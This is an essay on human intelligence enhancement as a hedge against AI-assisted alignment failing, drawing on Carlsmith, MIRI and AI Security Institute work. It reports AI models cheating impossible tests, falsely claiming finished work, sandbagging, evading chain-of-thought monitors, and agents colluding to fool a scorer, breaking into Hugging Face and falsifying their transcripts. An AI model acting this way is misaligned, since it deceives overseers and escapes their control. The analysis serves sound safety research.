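# Human intelligence enhancement as a hedge against the failure of AI-assisted alignment

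## What the hedge is and what it insures against

Alignment researchers try to work out how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, including systems far more capable than their builders. Nobody yet knows how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks humans at nearly everything, and most plans for finding out rely on AI to do much of the research. A small group of researchers wants to add human brainpower by using biology to make people smarter. They hope to produce many people who can solve problems that today's best scientists can't.

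The strongest advocates of human intelligence enhancement tend to think that AI-assisted alignment will fail. Someone who thinks it has a fair chance of working might still want enhancement as a hedge. The value of that hedge depends on how and when AI-assisted alignment fails, and on whether anyone notices.

### Letting one generation of AI align the next

AI-assisted alignment means using AI systems to do a growing share of the research on making later AI systems safe. The main reason to do this is speed. AI systems increasingly help build better AI systems, and if that process speeds up while safety research still depends on humans, who are few and slow, they probably won't finish in time.

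The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) starts from this worry in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and adds a second reason. He describes an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a phrase he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike), which is AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If people could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build this lesser system, which is no harder, and let it help with the rest. There may also be worlds in which people could build the superintelligence only with the lesser system's help. The argument only compares the two difficulties, though, and Carlsmith grants that both systems could be out of reach.

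Anthropic already has a policy something like this division of labour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out steps for slowing the field down. Under one of them, a trial rule, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the state of the art to do research meant to make the next one more capable for fourteen days after training ends. Models that the company has judged safe for internal use will continue to do security and safety research during that time, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

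Most figures on how much AI research AI systems now do come from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Anthropic's figure, from September, is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The one outside check is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found benchmark scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly as a research assistant.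 Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. None of these figures isolates alignment research. The closest evidence is in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind two recent models.

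### What the AI plan needs

Carlsmith thinks that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is "unfortunately plausible" on each of three requirements.

People have to be able to evaluate the work, because developers train AI systems on judgements of what is good and act on the results. Bad judgements can therefore harm both the training and the decisions that follow. One can judge a piece of research by reading it or by asking what sort of process produced it. There is usually good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get things right. Such evidence is much harder to get for an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on reading the output. Even without bad intent, the system may flatter the evaluator's biases, find a way to cheat the test, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. Carlsmith expects these problems to be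 worst where neither experiment nor formal proof can settle whether the work is right.

People also have to deal with scheming. An AI system schemes when it secretly and deliberately works against its developers' control to gain power for its own ends. A scheming research assistant could slip flaws into its results. It could also hold back good work it is able to do, which researchers call sandbagging. Scheming may not arise in the systems people want to use, or people may detect and prevent it. If neither happens, they could still try to get safe, expert-level research out of a schemer, an option that Carlsmith finds "quite scary".

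The last requirement is resources, including time, computing power, staff, money and data. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and making AI good at any particular job takes a lot of dull, job-specific work. Carlsmith worries most about time. A laboratory could build a trustworthy AI researcher and still fail if a more capable, less trustworthy system arrives before the researcher has done enough. His only answer is that people have to do the work and make time for it, which means restraint in building more capable AI.

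Even if all three requirements hold, the plan can fall short, because no amount of research at the level of top human experts may be enough. Carlsmith's two options in that case are never to build superintelligence or to use what he calls "enhanced human labor". He supports efforts toward the latter if they are ethical and cautious. His category is broad and includes whole brain emulation, which means running a particular person's brain as a program on a computer. He values emulation because it would be fast and easy to copy, advantages that biological methods lack. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of the alternatives to AI-assisted alignment.

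### Making people smarter

From here on, "enhancement" means only the biological part of Carlsmith's category, which covers interventions on the body that raise a person's ability to solve hard problems and excludes software tools. The germline route influences the genes of future children by selecting embryos, editing them, or making custom eggs and sperm. Its handicap is that these children must be born and grow up before they can do research. The adult route enhances adults through means such as gene editing in the brain, implants, drugs or cell transplants. Advocates want enhancement strong enough to produce many people at or above the level of today's best researchers.

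The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than most. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the general case. Alignment looks solvable to MIRI, but it thinks humans are nowhere near solving it and that, at their current level of ability, believing they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely thinking one knows, yet alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. In most sciences, people survive such mistakes and can learn from them, but MIRI thinks the first serious mistake with superintelligence may kill everyone.

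They argue that handing the problem to AI doesn't help. An AI able to solve what defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and since nobody has the right answers to train it on, nobody could check whether its proposal was safe. Carlsmith partly agrees. He too thinks that AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of expert-level alignment research, so the useful systems and the dangerous ones may well be the same. But he expects people to be able to test a great deal of alignment research by experiment, and to use the results to build better ways of judging the rest. Much of the disagreement between the two plans is about whether experimental results can be used this way.

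MIRI argues that smarter humans would be different because humans come "pre-aligned". In its view, the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and a modestly enhanced person would have the same brain architecture and emotions. Other people could still follow that person's reasoning. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnologists on the same site, If Anyone Builds It, adds that people have some chance of telling which very smart people are kind and which are closer to sociopathic. MIRI sees no comparable starting point with AI systems, even those trained to sound human.

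The comparison has a lot going for it, but it promises less than the word "pre-aligned" suggests. The people now racing to build superintelligence also have ordinary human motives, and on MIRI's account they are about to get everyone killed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems of trust among enhanced people to be manageable if those people start out visibly altruistic, the enhancement goes slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution, but they call it reasonable to worry about a grab for power. The site's description of the enhancement as "modest" is also in some tension with its call for researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Nobody has met such a person, so any confidence about that person's motives is extrapolated from people who are less intelligent.

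The step from smarter to better calibrated is weaker still. MIRI's example is Einstein, who got general relativity right from slender evidence, well before satellite clocks could have confirmed it. But he also spent his last decades on a unified field theory that didn't work out, so extreme ability evidently doesn't prevent such failures. If Anyone Builds It claims only that people somewhat beyond his level "might" catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting success where none was coming.

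The advocates acknowledge such limits. They consider it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, but claim with more confidence that it is a highly leveraged option on which the world spends too little. They tell biotechnologists, "We don't claim this would be easy or guaranteed". They offer it as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown of AI development, and say it cannot run alongside that development because the enhanced researchers would themselves need years or decades to work on alignment.

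Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, works on enhancement at the Berkeley Genomics Project. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he explains why he expects human intelligence amplification, or HIA, to lower the risk of extinction from AI. His shortest argument is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. He says this is "not actually a proof" and leaves the case against HIA for later. The test is evidence only about the direction of the effect, and a funder also needs to know its size. Benson-Tilsen also cites Yudkowsky's judgement in support of his view, and notes that it assumes somebody has first delayed advanced AI for a while, if only precariously.

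### When the hedge pays

A hedge is an investment that someone makes because it pays off if the main plan fails. A couple planning a June garden wedding might put down a deposit on a marquee. If the day is dry, they will have wasted the money, but they won't much mind. They have to pay in winter, long before any forecast is useful. The marquee would protect them from rain, but a gale that wrecked the garden would wreck the marquee too.

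Yudkowsky and Soares don't need this way of thinking, because they are nearly sure that it will rain. It is for people who put real weight on AI-assisted alignment succeeding. For them, money spent on enhancement pays off as a hedge only if five things happen:

1. AI-assisted alignment fails.
2. The people in charge notice the failure before it is too late to act.
3. Enough time remains for enhanced researchers to exist and do their work.
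4. Enhancement works, in the sense that it produces people who are good enough, and enough of them.
5. Those people solve alignment or find another way out.

The chance of a payoff is the product of five probabilities, each of which takes the earlier steps as given:

P(payoff) = P(fails) × P(noticed | fails) × P(time | fails, noticed) × P(works | fails, noticed, time) × P(way out | all of the above)

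The upright bar means "given that". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.5 for failure, 0.5 for noticing, 0.3 for time, 0.4 for enhancement working and 0.3 for a way out. Their product is 0.009, or 0.9%, even though no single link looks hopeless. Because the links are multiplied, changing any one of them changes the product by the same proportion. If the chance of enough time rose from 0.3 to 0.9, say, because governments had agreed to stop AI development, the product would triple to 2.7%. Whether a chance of about 1% or 3% is worth funding depends on how much it costs and what else the money could do.

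The conditions behind each bar matter because the links depend on one another. Some of these dependencies help the hedge. People who notice a failure have a reason to stop, so time is more likely to remain after a noticed failure than a general forecast of AI progress would suggest. Carlsmith similarly writes that AI research assistants who fall short of his milestone could still find evidence that the problem is this hard, and so help bring about the restraint that enhancement needs. Other dependencies hurt the hedge. If AI-assisted alignment failed because the problem is extremely hard, it is extremely hard for enhanced people too, so the last link weakens just when the hedge is needed, like the gale in the wedding example. If it failed because the AI assistants schemed, the failure is much weaker evidence of how hard alignment would be for a very able person whom others can trust.

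The second link is also doubtful, because the alignment research could be wrong while everyone in charge believes it has succeeded. Nobody would then call on the reserve of enhanced researchers, however good it is. Enhanced researchers might catch such an error, which MIRI considers their main purpose, but only if they are already at work when the mistake happens.

Enhanced people could satisfy the last link without solving alignment. MIRI's appeal to biotechnologists suggests that they might instead design better treaties, policies and professional norms, or speed up ordinary science and medicine so much that there is less reason to rush toward superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen describes a more social mechanism. AI researchers can now dismiss warnings by thinking that the critics don't understand the technology, but this would be harder if a great many people who were plainly smarter and better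 informed all said that nobody should build it. He also hopes that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger for themselves, though he concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into falsehoods. These alternatives raise the final probability, but most of them require many enhanced people, since a small team might solve a theoretical problem but could hardly replace the economic case for AI. The more people an alternative requires, the harder it is to satisfy the links about having enough time and about enhancement working.

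The five numbers depend on the kind of failure, and three kinds matter most. First, AI assistants may be capable of the research while people have no good way to trust what they produce. Second, AI systems may be excellent at experiments but poor at the conceptual part of alignment, which people can check only by argument and judgement. Third, governments may halt AI development while biotechnology continues, a course that Amodei considers neither practical nor desirable, Mynavi News reports. In that case, the AI plan stalls because it lacks better AI, everyone knows it has stalled, and enhancement has time to proceed for as long as the halt lasts.

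## When AI research assistants cannot be trusted

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that could do alignment research as well as its best staff, but the staff are afraid to rely on its work. Making the system more capable won't help, because it is already capable enough. The staff lack a good reason to believe its results.

Cheating and false reports are the least sinister causes, since neither requires a plan against anybody. An assistant cheats when it passes a test without doing the task being tested, and it reports falsely when it claims to have finished or checked something that it hasn't. If training rewards good scores, it also rewards any trick that the scorer misses. According to Forkast, which drew on OpenAI's report on its model GPT-5.6 Sol, the model changed a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. A reader who builds on such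 a result without redoing the calculation won't catch the false claim.

Sabotage and sandbagging are worse than ordinary mistakes. Carlsmith points out that missing a saboteur's flaws generally does more harm than missing ordinary ones, because a saboteur sets out to undermine safety work. Sandbagging may leave no flaw to find, because a weak idea from an assistant that is holding back looks just like a weak idea from one that has nothing better. Open refusal wastes researchers' time but does less damage, because they know about it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with 33% of simulated safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

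### What people would have to do themselves

A laboratory that cannot trust its AI research assistants could adopt one of three policies, each of which leaves different work to people. The strictest is to ban AI from alignment research altogether. The laboratory could instead accept AI work only where a machine can check the result, or accept any AI work that people have reviewed.

Under a ban on AI research assistants, people would have to do all the research themselves, from choosing questions to debugging code. Most of what they would lose is labour, and greater ability is a poor substitute for that. A mathematician twice as good as anyone alive still has limited hours, and much experimental work is fixing broken software, which ordinary engineers do well. Enhanced researchers would help by choosing better questions, so that the field wasted less of its remaining labour. They might also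 do conceptual work that no number of other researchers could do.

If the laboratory accepts only machine-checked work, AI can still write proofs for a proof-checking program to verify, or tune a method until a measured score improves. People still have to decide whether the formal statement captures what they care about and work out what the higher score means. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting experimental or formal work than conceptual work from AI that may be scheming, because people can judge experimental and formal work without trusting its source. But he says the checks must be robust, and people must have strong methods against sandbagging and block the AI's other ways of doing catastrophic harm. Even then, he wants the arrangement to be temporary.

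Greater human ability probably has the most effect under this policy, because one person who finds the right thing to prove can have a thousand assistants work on proving it, while a poor choice wastes all their work.

If people review everything, AI can do conceptual work too, and reviewing becomes the bottleneck. In an invented example, assistants produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are flawed. Ordinary reviewers who catch 80% of the flaws let ten through, and enhanced reviewers who catch 95% let two or three through. Adding a second ordinary reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would also cut the ten to two. But an AI sabotaging the research would hide flaws where people of ordinary ability tend not to look, so the second reviewer would often miss whatever the first one missed. Carlsmith similarly worries that a giant team of average online gig workers would probably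 struggle to judge a new result in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. The more skilfully AI hides its flaws, the more the reviewers' ability matters compared with how many reviewers there are.

### Cheating, false reports and a break-in

In 2026, Anthropic gave its models coding problems that have no honest solution and counted how often they tried to cheat the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 45% of cases, and in 12.5% when its instructions warned against cheating, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Opus 4.6 tried just as often without the warning, but the warning lowered its rate only to 37.5%, All Things How reported.

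Most coding tasks can be solved honestly, so 45% is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in ordinary work. But research is full of impossible tasks, because some conjectures are false and some effects don't exist, and nobody can screen these out in advance. An assistant that cheats when honest work fails is least reliable when the right answer is "this doesn't work", which is often the answer people most need to hear in alignment.

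Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a related fault in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Apollo found no deception in its other tests of covert action. GPT-5.5 was also the first OpenAI model that never sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in one family of Apollo's tests, although in one of those tests it showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to sandbag. The 29% rate is good evidence that the model's reports are unreliable, but weak evidence of scheming. A laboratory could deal with much of the problem by checking every claim of completion, which a program can often do.

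Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and METR considered none of those values reliable. Alignment researchers need such measurements to judge which models are dangerous, so cheating undermines those judgments as well as their research results.

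In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work of fooling the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was out of bounds.

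The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators report that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

None of these agents was doing alignment research, and trying to get a passing score is very different from seeking power over people. Still, a laboratory that accepts only machine-checked work relies on the kind of program that these agents spent days trying to fool. Human reviewers would have trouble too, because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The falsifications were small, and wherever agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they were trying to trick the scorer, not a human reader. But a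 reviewer would want to use such a transcript like a laboratory notebook, as a record of what the agent did.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This cooperation may matter more in the long run, because many schemes for supervising AI use one system to check another. Better security would help, but researchers doubt that it will prevent similar incidents by itself, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports.

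### Better behaviour that is harder to check

In its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI claimed that Astra is better aligned than Sol but admitted that it is harder to monitor. Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second AI system can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's chains of thought tend to be shorter and less informative. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when testers told it to shape its chain of thought in a particular way, it complied in 60.9% of cases where the chain was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When they told it to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, it could do so without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging.

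For research, the sandbagging result is the most troubling. OpenAI acknowledges that if a model underperformed on safety research, it would be hard to tell from its actions alone whether it had failed on purpose, and the chain of thought was supposed to help settle such cases. But the testers asked for this behaviour, so the result is evidence of ability, not inclination. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and a specialised monitor that could see everything the model did caught almost all sabotage.

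OpenAI nonetheless expects that, if later models decline in the same way, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and rates the chances as "very high" that within a year this kind of monitoring will no longer serve its current purpose.

Astra's behaviour, meanwhile, improved a good deal. In the test closest to research use, Apollo looked for falsified data labels in a simulated project on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. In another 20,000 runs, where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra safety research tasks in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals.

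A laboratory would want a research assistant like that if it could trust the figures, but at the highest reasoning setting Astra showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weren't substantial evidence either way. The publication Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well only to pass the tests.

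### Whether developers can repair the problem

The same record supports a more hopeful reading, in which developers find misbehaviour and train it away. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained models to consult explicit principles against scheming before they acted. o3's rate of covert actions in controlled tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, according to BrainAI Pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard hacking tasks. Sol attempted the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, whereas Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's training but says it built no training tasks to target this test, so the training seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar case.

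Carlsmith gives an economic reason to expect more of this. Cheating and flattery also hinder commercial work and efforts to make AI more capable, so companies have a strong incentive to fix them. In 2025, he also thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If he is right, and the first expert-level research assistants resemble those models, laboratories may never face the worst kind of distrust.

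A model can learn to recognise tests as well as to behave. The 2025 researchers gave the same warning about their own results, and they still saw rare but serious failures. If a laboratory trains away every visible symptom, its assistant may be trustworthy or may only behave well when it recognises a test, and its test scores could be identical in both cases. If it only behaves well in tests, the hedge fails at the second link, because nobody notices that anything is wrong. Crude cheating like that seen in early 2026 is fairly useful because it is easier to notice.

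How quickly trust can be repaired also matters, because enhancement is slow. If developers restored trust within five years, children enhanced as embryos today would be about four years old by then. Unless a method of enhancing adults worked much faster, the hedge would help only if distrust lasted until those children had grown up and trained. Cheating and false reports seem unlikely to last that long, given how much their rates changed from one model to the next. Scheming by AI that can tell when it is being tested might, so someone who funds enhancement as a hedge against untrustworthy assistants is mostly insuring against that kind of scheming.

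### Why one laboratory's refusal is not enough

Suppose a laboratory decides that it can't trust its AI research assistants. Its alignment researchers go back to working at human speed, while its competitors keep using theirs. Long before any enhanced researcher is ready, one of them may build the dangerous system that the laboratory was trying to avoid.

Partial distrust could make this worse, even inside a single company. Carlsmith notes that research on making AI more capable benefits a great deal from numerical measures of success. A company that uses AI only for work a machine can check can therefore keep much of the AI's help with capabilities, but it loses help with the parts of alignment that need judgement. The precaution is sensible, but it would widen the gap between capabilities and alignment.

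OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was a small test of one company stopping alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. The pause in certain frontier training lasted two weeks. OpenAI held back a large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. These delays may have hurt a company in a race, but they were far shorter than the time it takes to raise a child.

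Restraint in how companies design models has the same weakness. Safety researchers worried that Astra's looped design, which runs the same parts of the network repeatedly, would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. (OpenAI is fairly sure that the design didn't cause Astra's new control over its chain of thought.) Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, warned in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might", and he wants an industry-wide standard.

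A refusal by one laboratory still has some value. Laboratories train similar models in similar ways, so a detailed account of why one of them stopped trusting its assistants is evidence about the others' assistants. If that evidence persuades the other laboratories to stop, there will be time for enhancement. If it doesn't, the cautious laboratory's admission that AI-assisted alignment isn't working will have strengthened the first two links of the hedge but done almost nothing for the third.

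### Whether much smarter people would be easier to trust

The objection that nobody can inspect an AI research assistant's mind also applies to enhanced human researchers. An AI system at least produces a chain of thought, even if it is unreliable, and engineers can examine its internal workings, while a person offers neither. Anyone who fears machines far smarter than people should also fear people far smarter than anyone now alive, who would still have the ordinary human desire for status.

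MIRI replies that people trust one another because they have long experience of ordinary human motives, which MIRI expects enhanced people to keep, and that this trust never depended on inspecting anyone. Good behaviour from an AI system is weaker evidence, because training selects for the behaviour and many different inner workings could produce it. On this view, a decent person made somewhat smarter would keep the motives that made them decent, but a more capable AI system might pursue something that its good behaviour never revealed.

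The reply is more convincing for small changes than for large ones, and some human researchers with ordinary motives still fabricate data. AI is also easier to trust than a person in one respect. Apollo could run the same research task on Astra 10,000 times and count the false labels, but nobody can expose a person to the same temptation 10,000 times without her remembering it, or retrain her if she gives in.

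However, people are less alike than copies of a model. When hundreds of agents run on one or two models, most of them are likely to share the same weaknesses. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in. A dishonest enhanced researcher would have colleagues with different genes, upbringings and loyalties, and some of them could understand her work well enough to expose her dishonesty. An institution that selected all its researchers for the same traits would lose part of that protection.

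The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer modest enhancement of many different people to extreme enhancement of a few. But if the flaws in AI research are too subtle for today's best reviewers to catch, or the conceptual problems too hard for them to solve, modestly enhanced people may not be capable enough either. The people who are capable enough would be the hardest for anyone else to check.

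## When AI does experiments well and conceptual work badly

An AI research assistant could be honest, run experiments better than any human, and still be poor at deciding what the experiments mean. It would be weak at conceptual alignment research, which people can check only by argument and judgement. Better ways of catching deception wouldn't help, because the assistant wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

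*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes for the sake of argument that the AI isn't scheming. It concludes that a laboratory could still release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it had shown the system to be safe.

### Tasks without an answer key

Under the plan, a laboratory starts with a model it has good reason to trust, Agent 0, and uses it to study a more capable successor, Agent 1. That research ends in an "overall safety assessment", which estimates how likely it is that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage. People do a smaller share of the research at each step, and one mistaken assessment can undermine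 every later step.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks have unclear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as with working out what a paper implies. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down how. The tasks they call "hard-to-supervise" are more worrying because human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Using a large panel of judges can average out random mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that they all tend to make.

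Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, the decisive test would be to give a very capable AI real power and watch what it does, but a bad result could be catastrophic before anyone had time to learn from it.

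Researchers measure proxies that they hope track what they care about. They count lies in honesty tests, look for warning signs inside the model, or study small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Counting is well defined, but deciding what a low count means for a more capable system in an untested situation is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Running the tests also takes judgement. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting that might provoke them, and interpret the transcripts. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a worthless result look valid.

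### Ten findings that share a flaw

A safety assessment will usually rely on several results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that whether these results together make up for the weakness of each depends on how they are related. Studies that share methods, assumptions or authors can all be wrong together, and whoever combines them has to judge how likely that is.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters. Suppose researchers start out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and they run ten tests. A safe model always passes. A scheming model has an even chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming:

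P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002

That is about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, for instance that the model can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, a schemer passes everything. Its chance of ten passes is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the sum becomes:

P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025

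The risk is now about 2.5%, a hundred times what the researchers would report if they treated the tests as independent. The ten tests provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. A thousand more tests of the same sort would barely help, because the risk can't fall below 2.4% while the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. But if one person notices the assumption and checks it, and this cuts that chance to 1%, the risk falls to about 0.3%.

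This is the strongest reason to think that a few exceptional people could matter even in a field with millions of AI workers. But the 10% was a guess, because nobody can measure how likely ten studies are to share a flaw that no one has thought of.

### Honest mistakes that are hard to spot

People make all these mistakes without AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more mistakes that reviewers miss, mainly because of how developers train the systems. Rewarding work that human judges approve of removes only the errors those judges can see. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce so many studies that nobody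 can keep track of how they overlap. The solution for aligning superintelligence may ultimately depend on arguments that no human can follow.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but there is little evidence that it has already occurred. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in current models, including convincing but false proofs, oversold results and cheating on hard tasks, but they grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Once somebody has noticed a strange kind of mistake, it can even be easier to find than an ordinary one, since a program can search every file name in a project in seconds.

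If training on human approval leaves an AI with the errors its raters miss, a reviewer with different blind spots is extremely useful, and an enhanced reviewer who notices more is even more useful. But if developers also train the AI on her approval, the errors that survive will be the ones she misses. A laboratory with a few enhanced researchers should probably use most of them as auditors and keep their judgments out of training.

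### Three ways for the plan to fail

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In the first, Agent 0 was scheming all along and sabotages the research. In the second, people and AI together fail to find a way to align the next agent, and know they have failed. In the third, the subject of their paper, the research contains errors that nobody detects, so the laboratory is confident but wrong.

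The best of these outcomes for the hedge is knowing that no solution has been found. Nobody needs persuading that AI-assisted alignment has failed, there is an obvious reason to stop building more capable systems, and people will be asking who could do better. The failure is also weaker evidence that the problem is hard than it would be if the AI had been good at everything, because nobody has yet applied much first-rate conceptual work to it. Undetected error is far worse, since a laboratory that thinks it has succeeded won't ask anyone for help.

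The effect of a conceptually weak AI depends on how visible its weakness is. If its arguments are obviously bad, users will get annoyed and conclude that they need something better. Plausible bad arguments are more dangerous because users may not notice the flaws.

### Carlsmith's route from experiments to arguments

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is the hardest part to automate, but he thinks that success with experiments can help with the rest. He sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, and anyone can see whether it improved. Normal science, such as biology or physics, needs more judgement, but experiments and mathematics provide checks, and people have a good record of telling good work from bad. In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people can only think and argue, and they keep disagreeing. He counts much of alignment research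 as normal science.

Suppose that AI could do experimental alignment research as well as the top human experts. A laboratory could use it to improve the methods for judging research. One family of methods, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone, for example by splitting it into smaller questions or by having AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. With enough automated experimenters, the laboratory could try hundreds of versions on questions with known answers and keep those that led judges to the right answers. It could also study how an AI that behaves well on work people can check behaves on work that people can't check, and get much better at interpreting what happens inside the model. It would then use the best of these methods to judge the AI's conceptual work.

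He has other grounds for hope. Ideas about deceptive AI and about scalable oversight began as pure theory, and some became testable as AI improved. Conceptual work doesn't have to wait for laboratory results, so it might even turn out easier to automate. In 2025, he already found AI better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. And he is "cautiously optimistic" that a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher, the milestone he cares most about, needs no major advance of the uncheckable kind. If so, people could do the necessary conceptual work mostly by themselves. (Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, where he works on the values of its Claude models.)

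Someone must still decide whether a method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about training AI on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones. Nobody can measure how well it carries over without being able to mark the harder tasks. They also doubt that debate and similar schemes will be enough, because these have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

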